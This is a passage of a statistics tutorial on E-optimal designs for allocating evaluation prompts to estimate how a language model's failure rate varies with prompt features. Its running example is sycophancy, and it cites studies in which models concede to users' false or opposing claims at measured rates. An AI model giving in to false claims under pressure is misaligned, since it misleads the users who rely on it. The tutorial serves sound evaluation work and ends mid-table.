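# E-optimal allocation of evaluation prompts for estimating how a model's failure rate varies with prompt features

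## How does a failure rate become a surface over prompt features?

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with where to take measurements. Given a statistical model with unknown coefficients and a fixed number of observations, it determines which settings to observe and what share of the observations to take at each, so that the coefficients are estimated as precisely as possible. People who test language models face the same problem. They write or collect prompts, run a model on them and grade the responses, and they can do this for only a limited number of prompts. E-optimality is one of several criteria for allocating observations, and it minimises the variance of the least precisely estimated combination of coefficients.

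In 1918 the Danish statistician Kirstine Smith, working with Karl Pearson in London, proposed optimal designs for polynomial models. Most of the modern theory goes back to the American statistician Jack Kiefer. According to *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), Kiefer gave the optimality criteria their letter names in 1958, and a year later he and Jacob Wolfowitz began to treat a design as a set of proportions instead of whole-number counts. This approach, called the approximate theory, made many problems solvable because proportions, unlike counts, can vary smoothly.

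### One rate or a surface

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model gives in to a user's false claim, and can pay for 1,000 prompts. Each prompt is a whole scripted conversation in which the user makes a false claim and keeps pressing it. A grader marks the conversation as a failure if the model agrees with the claim at the end. The conversations vary in how confident the user sounds and how many turns the user spends pressing the claim.

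A measured failure rate depends on the mix of prompts used to measure it. If a model fails on 20% of some mix, running 1,000 prompts drawn from it gives a fairly precise estimate, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, but the estimate applies only to that mix. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials in which a user made a false medical claim to one of five open-weight models. The models gave in 6.99% of the time when the user challenged an answer they had already given, and 2.53% of the time when the claim came in the opening message. At those rates, the same models would have a failure rate of 6.5% on a test set where 90% of the prompts were challenges and the rest were opening claims, and 3.0% if the proportions were reversed.

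The alternative is to estimate a failure-rate surface, which gives the probability of a failing response as a function of the prompt features. A prompt feature is any measurable property of a prompt that the evaluator can set or select on. The evaluator can use the surface afterwards to calculate the overall failure rate for any mix of users, including one that nobody foresaw when the test was run. The surface also shows which conversations the model handles worst, which is usually what a developer most wants to know.

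Researchers already fit regressions of this kind. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) scored English prompts from 1 to 4 on aspects of fluency such as vocabulary and mechanics, then regressed the quality of 34 models' responses on those scores. Each extra point of fluency was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality, on a five-point scale. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the running example. Four people rated how much pressure each user statement put on the listener, and the researchers used these ratings in a logistic regression to predict whether the model conceded. Each extra unit of rated pressure raised the odds of conceding by about 30% for Ministral 14B and roughly halved them for the two GPT-6 models.

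In a linear regression like the one Zhou and colleagues used, moving from 1 to 2 on a scale must change the prediction by the same amount as moving from 3 to 4, and each feature's effect must be the same whatever the values of the other features. Both restrictions look doubtful for language models under pressure from users.

### The quadratic response surface

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had a scripted user contradict a model's verdict on short moral stories in one of three tones: hesitant, fairly confident or certain. They compared each conversation with a control that left out the contradiction. The first three columns of figures below show how much more often the model reversed its verdict than in the control, in percentage points. The remaining columns, calculated from those three, give the plain average and the coefficients of the quadratic curve through the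 three values, with the tones coded −1, 0 and +1.

| Model | Hesitant (−1) | Fairly confident (0) | Certain (+1) | Average | Linear coefficient | Squared coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 25.2 | 39.8 | 21.0 | 28.7 | −2.1 | −16.7 |
| sonnet-5 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 31.2 | 25.2 | +6.4 | −1.0 |
| haiku-4.5 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 | 20.3 | −12.4 | +8.8 |

Anyone who saw only the averages would take these for three models that differ somewhat in degree. In fact one peaks in the middle, one climbs and one falls. A straight line would not rescue the case of gpt-5-mini either: its linear coefficient is close to zero, so the line would suggest that the user's confidence hardly matters, when moving from hesitant to fairly confident adds 14.6 points and moving on to certain takes away 18.8. (Moral stories have no agreed right answer, so the user here voices an opposing opinion and not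 a false claim. It would be odd if curves like these turned up only there.)

The data in *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, look tidier. Sycophancy rose at each step as the user went from a plain statement to a belief to a conviction, though most of the rise came between statement and belief and very little between belief and conviction. However, the study pooled three models and graded the tone of the reply instead of counting reversals.

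Features also interact. In the medical trials, fabricated evidence made models more likely to give in when the false claim opened the conversation, with the rate rising from 1.99% with no source to 2.53% with one and 3.08% with several. When the claim challenged an earlier answer, the rate instead fell from 8.69% to 6.63% and 5.67%. A regression with one slope for evidence would average the rise and the fall and describe neither setting correctly. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, including an interaction between the type of pressure and the turn setting improved the regression's fit, so the study compares types of pressure only within a turn setting.

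The simplest model with room for both bends and interactions is the quadratic response surface. It has a constant, a linear term and a square for each feature, and a product for each pair of features. With two features the failure rate at x = (x₁, x₂) is

θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₁₁x₁² + θ₂₂x₂² + θ₁₂x₁x₂

In the running example, x₁ is the user's stated confidence, which raters might score from 0 to 10, and x₂ is the number of turns, from one to nine. The evaluator rescales both to run from −1 to +1, so a score of 5 and a conversation of five turns both become 0. This choice of scale, origin and basis functions is called the coding. The design region is the set of feature combinations for which the evaluator can produce prompts, here the square with corners at (±1, ±1).

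It helps to separate what the evaluator controls from what the evaluator wants to learn. Write f(x) for the column of known terms (1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂², x₁x₂) and θ for the column of six unknown coefficients. The failure rate at x is then f(x)ᵀθ, where the raised T turns a column into a row, so that the expression multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up. With k features the number of coefficients is

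p = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2

which is 6 for two features and 21 for five. That grows much more slowly than the number of cells in a full grid. Ping and colleagues could cross every level of every factor because they had 1.2 million trials to spend. Five features at three levels each make 243 cells, and 1,000 prompts would put about four in each, far too few to read off a failure rate cell by cell. Spread over 21 coefficients the same budget goes a good deal further, provided the prompts are in the right places.

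### Why placement matters

A design is a list of feature combinations, called support points, with a share of the budget for each. If the support points are x₍₁₎, …, x₍ₙ₎ and the shares are w₁, …, wₙ, adding up to 1, the information matrix is the weighted sum

M = w₁ f(x₍₁₎)f(x₍₁₎)ᵀ + … + wₙ f(x₍ₙ₎)f(x₍ₙ₎)ᵀ

This is a square table of numbers with one row and one column per coefficient. Suppose the evaluator runs N prompts and each graded outcome scatters around the surface with variance σ². Then, as Dette and Grigoriev (2014), in *E-Optimal Designs for Second-Order Response Surface Models*, set out, the least-squares estimates of the coefficients have covariance matrix σ²M⁻¹/N. The diagonal of that matrix holds the variances of the single coefficients. The variance of the fitted failure rate at a point x is σ²/N times

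f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x)

and this last quantity is the prediction variance, stated per prompt and per unit of noise variance. None of these formulas contains a graded response. M depends only on where the prompts are, so the evaluator can compare two plans for spending the budget before running a single conversation.

Suppose the only feature is the user's confidence x, with f(x) = (1, x, x²), and the design gives −x and +x equal weight. Let m₂ be the average of x² over the prompts and m₄ the average of x⁴. Inverting M gives a variance of 1/m₂ for the slope (the coefficient of x) and 1/(m₄ − m₂²) for the curvature (the coefficient of x²), again per prompt and per unit of noise variance. The slope is easy to estimate when the prompts lie far from the centre. Since m₄ − m₂² is the variance of x² across the prompts, the curvature is easy to estimate when some prompts lie far from the centre and others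 near it.

The standard errors below are in percentage points of failure rate. They assume 1,000 prompts and a σ of 0.4, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail outcome when the failure rate is 20%.

| Placement of the 1,000 prompts | Standard error of slope | Standard error of curvature | Smallest eigenvalue of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | no estimate | no estimate | 0 |
| 500 at −1, 500 at +1 | 1.3 | no estimate | 0 |
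| 200 at −0.2, 600 at 0, 200 at +0.2 | 10 | 65 | 0.0004 |
| Evenly spread from −1 to +1 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 0.079 |
| 200 at −1, 600 at 0, 200 at +1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The third row is the most worrying, because it is what an evaluator gets by writing prompts that all sound more or less like a normal user. The regression will still return an estimate of the curvature, but with a standard error of 65 points, even a bend as large as gpt-5-mini's would be indistinguishable from noise. Narrowing the prompts to a fifth of the range multiplies the variance of the slope estimate by 25 and that of the curvature estimate by 625. Adding prompts is not a practical remedy, because it would take 625,000 in the narrow band to measure the curvature as well as 1,000 do across the full range.

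In the second row, by contrast, all the prompts are at the two ends. This gives the best possible estimate of the slope, but x² equals 1 for every prompt, so the data cannot separate the squared term from the constant.

With two features, their effects can also be confounded. In one arm of the experiment by Basta and colleagues, the simulated user made a mild statement on the first turn, a stronger one on the second and the strongest on the third, so strength and turn number increased together. If concessions change along the way, those conversations alone cannot show which feature was responsible, a limitation Basta and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated the effect of strength from a separate arm with a single turn of pressure at each level. Together the two arms cover five of the nine combinations of strength and turn. That was enough for their question, but a quadratic surface in two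 features has six coefficients, and estimating them all requires at least six distinct support points.

Huan and colleagues note that, for the standard criteria, there is always an optimal design with at most p(p + 1)/2 support points. In the running example, an optimal plan therefore needs between 6 and 21 kinds of conversation, however large the budget. The many prompts at each support point have the same confidence and number of turns but would normally involve different false claims.

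The evaluator still has to turn the shares into whole numbers of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the shares of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 in the last row of the table give exactly 200, 600 and 200, but a share of 1/7 would give 142.86, which the evaluator has to round. A design that assigns a whole number of prompts to each support point is called an exact design. Rounding does little harm with 1,000 prompts and a handful of support points, but it can matter quite a lot with 30 prompts.

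### Criteria and efficiency

Because M is a matrix, one design can be better than another in some respects and worse in others. The evaluator therefore has to choose a single number to optimise. Four choices recur below.

- A D-optimal design has the largest possible determinant of M, which gives the confidence ellipsoid for the coefficients the smallest volume.
- An E-optimal design has the largest possible smallest eigenvalue of M, so that the worst-estimated combination of coefficients, among all combinations of unit length, has the least variance.
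- A G-optimal design has the smallest possible maximum of the prediction variance over the design region.
- An I-optimal design has the smallest possible average of the prediction variance over the design region.

The D and E criteria concern the coefficients, while G and I concern the fitted surface. E-optimality depends on λ, the smallest eigenvalue of M, because the worst unit-length combination of coefficients has variance 1/λ per prompt and per unit of noise variance. The last design in the table has λ = 1/5, so its worst variance is 5. Kiefer showed in 1974 that no other design on the interval from −1 to +1 does better, so the split of 200, 600 and 200 is E-optimal for one feature. Proofs of this sort rest on equivalence theorems, which turn optimality into a condition that one can check at each point of the design region.

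The fitted curve has three coefficients and this design has three support points, so the curve passes exactly through the three group averages. The prediction variance at each support point is therefore one over its share of the prompts, or 5 at either end and 5/3 in the middle. With 1,000 prompts and σ = 0.4, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 2.8 percentage points at the extremes of confidence and 1.6 at the centre.

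A design's efficiency is the share of its budget that the optimal design would need to match it on the chosen criterion. For E-optimality, this is the design's smallest eigenvalue divided by the optimal design's. For D-optimality, it is the p-th root of the corresponding ratio of determinants. For G- and I-optimality, it is the optimal design's maximum or average prediction variance, respectively, divided by the design's own. The even spread in the fourth row of the table has an E-efficiency of 0.079/0.2, or about 40%, so spreading 1,000 prompts evenly would estimate the worst-estimated combination no more precisely than placing about 400 E-optimally.

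A design's efficiency depends on the criterion used to measure it. The D-optimal design for this curve, which places a third of the prompts at each of −1, 0 and +1, has a D-efficiency of 100% by definition but an E-efficiency of only 73%.

### What the theory assumes for now

Everything above relies on assumptions that do not quite hold for language models. The theory is easier to learn if we start with these assumptions and then remove them one at a time.

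We assume that the noise has the same variance σ² at every point of the design region and that the outcomes of different prompts are independent. Huan and colleagues point out that the variance formulas require only the right mean and covariance, not normality, so binary outcomes are not a problem in themselves. The equal-variance assumption is restrictive, since a pass-or-fail outcome varies more when the failure rate is near one half than when it is near zero. Independence is doubtful when several prompts reuse the same false claim.

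We also assume that the true failure rate has the quadratic form f(x)ᵀθ throughout the design region. The only error in the fitted surface then comes from noise, and running more prompts will always reduce it.

The last assumption is that the evaluator can set the features to any combination in the region. This is nearly true for scripted conversations about false claims, where the evaluator can make the user sound certain on the first turn or hesitant on the ninth. An evaluator who has to pick prompts from logs of real conversations has much less choice.

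## What worst case does an E-optimal design guard against, and how is optimality proved?

Take two quadratic failure-rate surfaces and subtract one from the other. The difference is itself a quadratic. If c is the vector of its coefficients, the surfaces differ by cᵀf(x) at a prompt with features x, and the average squared difference over the prompts in a design is

w₁(cᵀf(x₍₁₎))² + … + wₙ(cᵀf(x₍ₙ₎))² = cᵀMc

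When this number is close to zero, both surfaces imply nearly the same failure rate at every prompt, so the evaluator cannot tell from the graded responses which is right. The smallest eigenvalue λ is the minimum of cᵀMc over vectors c of length one. Making λ large therefore ensures that any two surfaces with clearly different coefficients imply clearly different failure rates for at least some of the prompts.

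With 500 prompts at each end of the confidence scale, λ is 0, because the curve x² − 1 is zero at every prompt. With 200 prompts at −1, 600 at 0 and 200 at +1, λ is 1/5. Under this second allocation, two curves whose coefficient vectors are ten percentage points apart have a root-mean-square difference of at least about 4.5 points over the prompts.

### The longest axis of the confidence ellipsoid

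After the fit, the coefficient vectors that remain plausible fill an ellipsoid centred on the estimate. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors of the information matrix M, and each axis has a length proportional to one over the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue, so the smallest eigenvalue gives the longest axis. An E-optimal design makes that axis as short as possible, while a D-optimal design minimizes the ellipsoid's volume and may leave the longest axis longer.

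With one feature, 1,000 prompts and σ = 0.4, the E-optimal split of 200, 600 and 200 gives standard errors of 2.8, 2.0 and 1.2 percentage points along the three axes of the confidence ellipsoid. The D-optimal split into thirds gives 3.3, 1.5 and 1.0. The E-optimal ellipsoid has 24% more volume but is less elongated.

### An adversary who picks the question

Estimating a single combination of coefficients, cᵀθ, is an easier problem. The estimate has variance (σ²/N)cᵀM⁻¹c, and a design that minimises this variance is called c-optimal. The c-optimal design for the slope puts half the prompts at each end. For the curvature, it puts a quarter at each end and half in the middle. For the failure rate at medium confidence, which is the constant θ₀, it puts all the prompts in the middle.

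These designs conflict, and when there are two or more coefficients, no design is best for every combination of them. Abraham Wald stated this in 1943, and Pukelsheim proves it in *On Linear Regression Designs Which Maximize Information*. For four combinations, the table compares the lowest variance any design can reach with the variances under the E-optimal and D-optimal designs. All variances are per prompt and per unit of noise variance. The slope is θ₁ and the curvature is θ₁₁.

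| Combination | Lowest possible | E-optimal (1/5, 3/5, 1/5) | D-optimal (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, θ₀ | 1 | 1.67 | 3 |
| Slope, θ₁ | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Curvature, θ₁₁ | 4 | 4.17 | 4.5 |
| (2θ₁₁ − θ₀)/√5 | 5 | 5 | 6.6 |

Suppose the evaluator commits to a design, and an adversary who has seen it picks the unit-length combination on which to judge it. The adversary will pick the eigenvector that belongs to λ, where the variance is 1/λ. The evaluator's best defence is the E-optimal design, because it minimizes this worst-case variance. A c-optimal design minimizes the variance for a known combination c, while an E-optimal design prepares for the worst c when c is unknown.

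*A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (Tarek, 2026) reaches the same interpretation differently. It derives five classical criteria, including c-optimality, from how far an analyst's beliefs should move during an experiment. Unlike those five, E-optimality arises only when the analyst is unsure which direction c to use and guards against the least favourable one.

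In the table, the E-optimal design estimates the curvature almost as precisely as possible, but its variance for the slope is two and a half times the minimum. Curvature is hard to estimate under any design, so an evaluator who minimises only the worst variance puts most of the effort there. This is reasonable for someone who suspects a bend like gpt-5-mini's, but wasteful for someone who mainly wants to know whether more confident users get worse answers.

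Against the E-optimal design, the adversary picks the combination in the last row. In terms of failure rates, it is the sum of the rates at the two ends minus three times the rate in the middle, all divided by √5. This number has no obvious practical use. The adversary picks it because the rules allow any combination of length one, and length depends on the coding. Huan and colleagues note that a D-optimal design stays D-optimal under any invertible linear recoding of the coefficients, and that this is not true in general of the other criteria.

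### The other worst case

G-optimality guards against a different worst case. Its adversary picks a point x in the design region and judges the design by the variance of the fitted failure rate there. The fitted rate is f(x)ᵀθ̂, where θ̂ is the vector of estimated coefficients, so this adversary can use only combinations of the form c = f(x), which with one feature means (1, x, x²). The combination (−1, 0, 2) is not a multiple of any of these, because its first and last entries have opposite signs. But f(x) can be longer than one, up to √3 at the ends of the scale.

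Under the E-optimal design, the largest variance of a unit-length combination of coefficients and the largest prediction variance are both 5, by coincidence. Under the D-optimal design, which splits the prompts into thirds, they are 6.8 and 3. The E-optimal design is therefore better for the worst-case combination, and the D-optimal design is better for the worst-case prediction. With 1,000 prompts and σ = 0.4, the largest standard error of the fitted failure rate is 2.8 percentage points under the E-optimal design and 2.2 under the D-optimal design.

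It is no accident that the D-optimal design does well on prediction variance. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved in a note of four pages that the following three conditions on a design are equivalent, where p is the number of coefficients:

- The design is D-optimal.
- The design is G-optimal.
- The maximum prediction variance over the design region is exactly p.

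The agreement between a criterion for the coefficients and one for the fitted surface was not obvious in advance. Because of the third condition, an evaluator can test whether a candidate design is optimal without comparing it with any other, by plotting its prediction variance over the region and checking that it never exceeds p.

For the split into thirds, the prediction variance at x is 3 − 4.5x²(1 − x²). On the interval from −1 to +1, its maximum is 3, reached at −1, 0 and +1. Because the model has three coefficients, a maximum of 3 proves that the split is both D- and G-optimal.

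The theorem also helps an evaluator choose the number of prompts. Whatever the shape of the design region, the smallest standard error an evaluator can guarantee for the fitted failure rate is σ√(p/N). With 1,000 prompts and σ = 0.4, this is 2.2 percentage points for one feature, 3.1 for two and 5.8 for five.

### Why D and G coincide

Sagnol (2014), in *Kiefer-Wolfowitz Equivalence Theorem, Duality*, gives a short step-by-step proof, which is helpful to see because the same argument fails for E-optimality. Here d(x) is the prediction variance f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x).

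The average of d(x) over the prompts in a design is always p, because it equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of M⁻¹M, the p × p identity matrix. A maximum cannot be smaller than an average, so the largest prediction variance is at least p for every design.

Next, let the evaluator move a small share α of the budget to a single point x. The information matrix becomes (1 − α)M + α f(x)f(x)ᵀ. The derivative of log det M in the direction of a matrix H is the trace of M⁻¹H, so as α leaves zero, the log determinant changes at the rate

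d(x) − p

If the design is D-optimal, no such move can increase the determinant, so d(x) ≤ p at every point of the region. Together with the first step, this means the largest prediction variance is exactly p. No design can make it smaller, so the D-optimal design is also G-optimal.

For the converse, suppose d(x) ≤ p everywhere but some other design has a larger determinant. The log determinant is a concave function of M, so it would start rising as soon as the evaluator moved budget towards the better design. But its initial rate of change is an average of d(x) − p over that design's support points, and none of these terms is positive, so no better design exists. A D-optimal design always exists and has a maximum d(x) of p, so every G-optimal design must have the same maximum and is therefore D-optimal.

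The theorem applies when the shares can be any proportions. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that with whole numbers of prompts the best designs for the two criteria differ, although rounding a good set of shares worsens the result only by a factor of the order of 1 + 1/N.

Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences use the theorem. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) extends it from single points to lists of answers in order to decide which questions to ask human raters. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses the original version to show that a suitable distribution over a model's responses exists.

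Mukherjee and colleagues give an example where picking questions uniformly at random works poorly. The model has three coefficients, and only one of the L questions carries any information about the second. Uniform sampling gives that question 1/L of the budget, so the smallest eigenvalue of M is 1/L. Giving it half of the budget raises the smallest eigenvalue to 1/2. With 100 questions, the random sample therefore has an E-efficiency of 2%. The D-optimal and E-optimal designs are the same in this example.

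E-optimal designs are generally not D-optimal or G-optimal, and the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem is not about E-optimality. The E-optimal design for one feature has a maximum prediction variance of 5. The theorem's third condition requires this maximum to equal p, the number of model parameters, which is 3 here, so the design is neither D-optimal nor G-optimal. It also puts three fifths of the budget at the centre, whereas no support point of a D-optimal design gets more than 1/p of the budget, or a third here, a result that Sagnol sets as an exercise.

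### A certificate for E-optimality

E-optimality has an equivalence theorem of its own. It replaces the prediction variance with a different function of x, which the evaluator builds from a matrix Z. This matrix must be nonnegative definite, meaning that cᵀZc is never negative, and its trace must be 1. The theorem states that a design is E-optimal if and only if there is such a Z for which

f(x)ᵀZf(x) ≤ λ at every point x of the design region,

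where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the design's own information matrix. I will call a Z that passes this test a certificate.

 The function f(x)ᵀZf(x) touches λ at every support point of the design.

Kiefer's *General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs (Approximate Theory)* (1974) extended the equivalence theorem from D-optimality to a wide family of criteria that includes E-optimality. According to Pukelsheim, that result covered only the simplest case of E-optimality, where the smallest eigenvalue has only one eigenvector direction. Pukelsheim's theorem covers the general case, and Dette and Grigoriev also credit Melas with a 1982 proof.

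One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Any Z of the required kind is a weighted average of matrices ccᵀ, where each c has length one and the weights add up to 1. The trace of MZ is then the same weighted average of the numbers cᵀMc, none of which is smaller than λ. It is also the average of f(x)ᵀZf(x) over the prompts, which cannot exceed the maximum over the region. So for every design and every Z,

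λ ≤ trace(MZ) ≤ maximum over x of f(x)ᵀZf(x)

Each Z therefore gives an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue of every possible design. If a design reaches that bound, no other design has a larger smallest eigenvalue.

The ceiling also gives a lower bound on the efficiency of a design that doesn't reach it. If an evaluator's software returns a design with λ = 0.18, and the evaluator has a Z with a ceiling of 0.2, they know the design is at least 90% efficient (0.18/0.2) without knowing the optimal design.

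It is harder to show that some design always reaches the lowest ceiling. If the adversary can choose at random, a matrix Z represents a lottery over unit-length combinations, and a design represents a lottery over prompts. With trace(MZ) as the evaluator's payoff, the game is linear in each of M and Z, so von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the payoff under best play is the same whoever moves first. The largest λ that a design can have therefore equals the lowest ceiling that a Z can give. Pukelsheim proves this with the duality theory of convex analysis, in a form that also covers many other criteria.

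Minimizing the highest value of f(x)ᵀZf(x) over the region is a problem in approximation theory, because f(x)ᵀZf(x) is a polynomial that is never negative. Dette and Grigoriev approach the E-optimal design problem this way.

### One feature in full

With one feature on the interval from −1 to +1, an evaluator can find the E-optimal design by hand. A natural first guess is to put a share w at each end and the remaining 1 − 2w in the middle. Both x² and x⁴ then average 2w over the prompts, and the information matrix, with rows and columns in the order constant, slope, curvature, is

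| | Constant | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 2w |
| Slope | 0 | 2w | 0 |
| Curvature | 2w | 0 | 2w |

The slope is separate from the rest and has eigenvalue 2w. The constant and the curvature together give two more eigenvalues, and the smaller of these is

½(1 + 2w − √(1 − 4w + 20w²))

Setting the derivative of the smallest eigenvalue to zero gives w = 1/5. The square root is then 1, and the three eigenvalues are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2. So among designs of this form, the shares 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 are best, with λ = 1/5.

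This does not yet rule out a better design with other support points, such as one with some prompts at ±0.5. The certificate does. The eigenvector that belongs to 1/5 is c = (−1, 0, 2)/√5, and with Z = ccᵀ the function in the theorem is

f(x)ᵀZf(x) = (2x² − 1)²/5

When x is between −1 and +1, 2x² − 1 is also between −1 and +1, so the function never exceeds 1/5. Therefore, no design on the interval can have a smallest eigenvalue above 1/5, and the design is E-optimal.

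The same function shows that the E-optimal design is unique. It equals 1/5 only at −1, 0 and +1, so an E-optimal design can place prompts only at these three points. The vector (−1, 0, 2) must also be an eigenvector of the design's information matrix with eigenvalue 1/5, which is true only if −1 and +1 each get 1/5 of the prompts.

These shares work because of the shape of the error in the fitted curve that is hardest to detect. That error is proportional to 2x² − 1, so the curve is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, or the reverse. The error is equally large at all three support points and smaller everywhere in between, so moving prompts to an intermediate level of confidence would only make it harder to detect.

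The polynomial 2x² − 1 is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree two. Pukelsheim and Studden (1993), in *E-Optimal Designs for Polynomial Regression*, showed that for a polynomial of any degree in one feature, the E-optimal design has its support where the Chebyshev polynomial of that degree reaches +1 or −1, and λ is one over the sum of that polynomial's squared coefficients. For the quadratic, λ is 1/(4 + 1) = 1/5. The cubic Chebyshev polynomial is 4x³ − 3x, so λ is 1/(16 + 9) = 1/25. Adding a cubic term would therefore require five times as many prompts to keep the worst variance the same.

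The exact shares matter less than the choice of support points. With 250 prompts at each end and 500 in the middle, λ is 0.191 and the E-efficiency is still 95%. With 100 at each end and 800 in the middle, the efficiency falls to 76%, about the same as for the split into thirds.

### When the smallest eigenvalue is repeated

In the example above, only one direction has the smallest eigenvalue, but a small change can produce a tie. Suppose that raters score the user's confidence from −2 (very hesitant) to +2 (very certain), and that the evaluator enters these scores, u, in the regression without rescaling them. This changes the coding but not the prompts or the true failure rate.

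The design again puts a share w at each end and the rest in the middle. The eigenvalue for the slope is 8w, which grows with w. The smaller of the two eigenvalues for the constant and the curvature falls once w exceeds 1/20, and it meets the slope eigenvalue at w = 3/32, where both equal 3/4. The smallest eigenvalue, λ, rises by 8 per unit of w up to that point and falls at a rate of 1.6 just after it. λ is therefore not differentiable at its maximum.

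The E-criterion is not differentiable at a repeated eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is the lower of two quantities that respond differently to a change in the design, so when the two are equal, it has no single rate of change. Setting a derivative to zero worked for the earlier coding but would miss the optimum here.

A single direction no longer provides a certificate either. The slope direction gives the function u², which rises to 4 at the ends. The other tied direction is (−3, 0, 1)/√10, and it gives (u² − 3)²/10, which is 0.9 in the middle. Both exceed 3/4. But a weighted average of the two, with weight 1/6 on the first and 5/6 on the second, gives

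3/4 − u²(4 − u²)/12

which never exceeds 3/4 between −2 and +2. The design is therefore E-optimal. The weights are the ones that make the two rates of change cancel, since 8 × 1/6 equals 1.6 × 5/6. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for multiple objective optimal regression designs* (2023) derives the E-optimality theorem from this idea, using subgradients, which take the place of derivatives at a corner.

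E-optimality is risky to use without considering how the feature is coded, because the coding changes the allocation. With scores from −1 to +1, the optimal allocation is 200, 600 and 200 prompts at the lowest, middle and highest scores. With scores from −2 to +2, it is about 94, 812 and 94, and the standard error of the fitted failure rate at the ends of the scale rises from 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points. The D-optimal allocation puts a third of the prompts at each score under either coding.

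With a tie, the evaluator also can't use Kiefer and Wolfowitz's argument for D-optimality, which checks the effect of moving some of the budget to a single point x. Two tied directions span a plane, and for any x that plane contains a direction c with cᵀf(x) = 0. Prompts at x give no information about that combination, so moving budget there lowers λ. This happens whether or not the design is optimal, so a test that tries one point at a time would pass every tied design, even one that could be improved. To improve a tied design, the evaluator has to move budget to several points at once.

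Pukelsheim and Studden give an extreme example in which the order of moves also matters. Their model is f(x) = (sin x, cos x), which might suit a cyclic feature such as the time of day mentioned in a prompt. If the adversary has to name a combination first, the evaluator can put every prompt at the most informative angle and get a variance of 1. If the evaluator has to choose the design first, the best available information matrix has both eigenvalues equal to 1/2, and the variance is 2 whatever the adversary picks. Knowing the combination in advance therefore halves the number of prompts needed to reach a given variance. In the quadratic example with scores from −1 to +1, knowing it in advance doesn't help, because the E-optimal design is also c-optimal for the combination that the adversary picks.

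The difference can be seen geometrically in the smallest convex body that contains the vectors f(x) and −f(x) for every x in the region. The largest ball around the origin that fits inside this body touches its surface in the direction that is hardest to estimate, even for an evaluator who knows the direction beforehand. Pukelsheim and Studden show that λ cannot exceed the squared radius of this ball. For the quadratic on [−1, 1], the best λ and the squared radius are both 1/5, but in the circular example the best λ is 1/2 and the squared radius is 1. *Geometry of E-Optimality* (Dette and Studden, 1993) closes this gap with a larger family of convex bodies, one of which always contains a largest ball whose squared radius equals the best λ.

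With more than one feature, the smallest eigenvalue is usually tied. In the 1970s, Galil and Kiefer, and independently Denisov and Popov, identified an information matrix for k features that each run from −1 to +1, and Dette and Grigoriev later proved that it is E-optimal. Its smallest eigenvalue occurs k(k + 1)/2 times, or three times when the features are confidence and number of turns. The ceiling of 1/5 still holds with several features, because an evaluator can use the certificate (2x₁² − 1)²/5, which depends only on the first feature.

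## Where does an E-optimal design place the prompts on a cube or a ball?

With one feature, the E-optimal design puts 200 of 1,000 prompts at each end of the scale and 600 in the middle. With several features, the placement depends on which combinations of feature values the evaluator can produce. If each feature can take any value from −1 to +1 regardless of the others, the design region is a cube (a square when there are two features). If the evaluator can't push several features to their extremes at once, the ball x₁² + … + xₖ² ≤ 1 is a simple model of the region.

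Galil and Kiefer's 1977 design for the cube was the best within a restricted class, and they conjectured that no design outside the class does better. For the ball, they found only the best design among those with a certain symmetry. Dette and Grigoriev settled both cases in 2014 and showed that the symmetric design for the ball is not the best overall.

### Two proportions settle the cube

An E-optimal design on the cube uses only the values −1, 0 and +1 of each feature. This follows from Dette and Grigoriev's certificate, which is the average of the one-feature certificates (2xᵢ² − 1)²/5 over all k features. An E-optimal design can have support points only where this certificate reaches its maximum of 1/5, which happens only when every feature is −1, 0 or +1.

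For a design that treats all features alike and uses both ends equally, two numbers are then enough. Let a be the share of prompts that have a given feature at an extreme, and b the share that have two given features at an extreme together. The eigenvalues of the information matrix are:

- a, for each slope.
- b, for each interaction, because x₁x₂ is zero unless both features are at an extreme.
- a − b, for the difference between two curvatures. This is the share of prompts with one feature at an extreme and the other in the middle.
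- The two solutions λ of (1 − λ)(a + (k − 1)b − λ) = ka², for combinations of the constant with the sum of the squared terms.

Raising b makes the interactions easier to estimate but the differences between curvatures harder. Galil and Kiefer looked for the point where b, a − b and the smaller solution in the last line are all equal. The condition a − b = b gives a = 2b. Putting λ = b and a = 2b into the equation gives

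(1 − b)kb = 4kb²

so k cancels, 1 − b = 4b, and therefore b = 1/5 and a = 2/5. Equating the eigenvalues is only a guess at the optimum, but the one-feature ceiling of 1/5 confirms it, since this design reaches the ceiling.

The smallest eigenvalue is thus 1/5 regardless of the number of features. With 1,000 prompts and σ = 0.4, the worst unit-length combination of coefficients has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, whether the evaluator studies two features or twenty. Adding features does not increase this error because one prompt can have many features at their extremes and so provide information about all of them. However, the smallest standard error that an evaluator can guarantee for the fitted failure rate, σ√(p/N), grows with the number of coefficients, p.

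### Two features and 1,000 prompts

With two features, only one allocation has a = 2/5 and b = 1/5 and uses both ends equally. In the running example, it looks like this.

| User's confidence | 1 turn | 5 turns | 9 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 10 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
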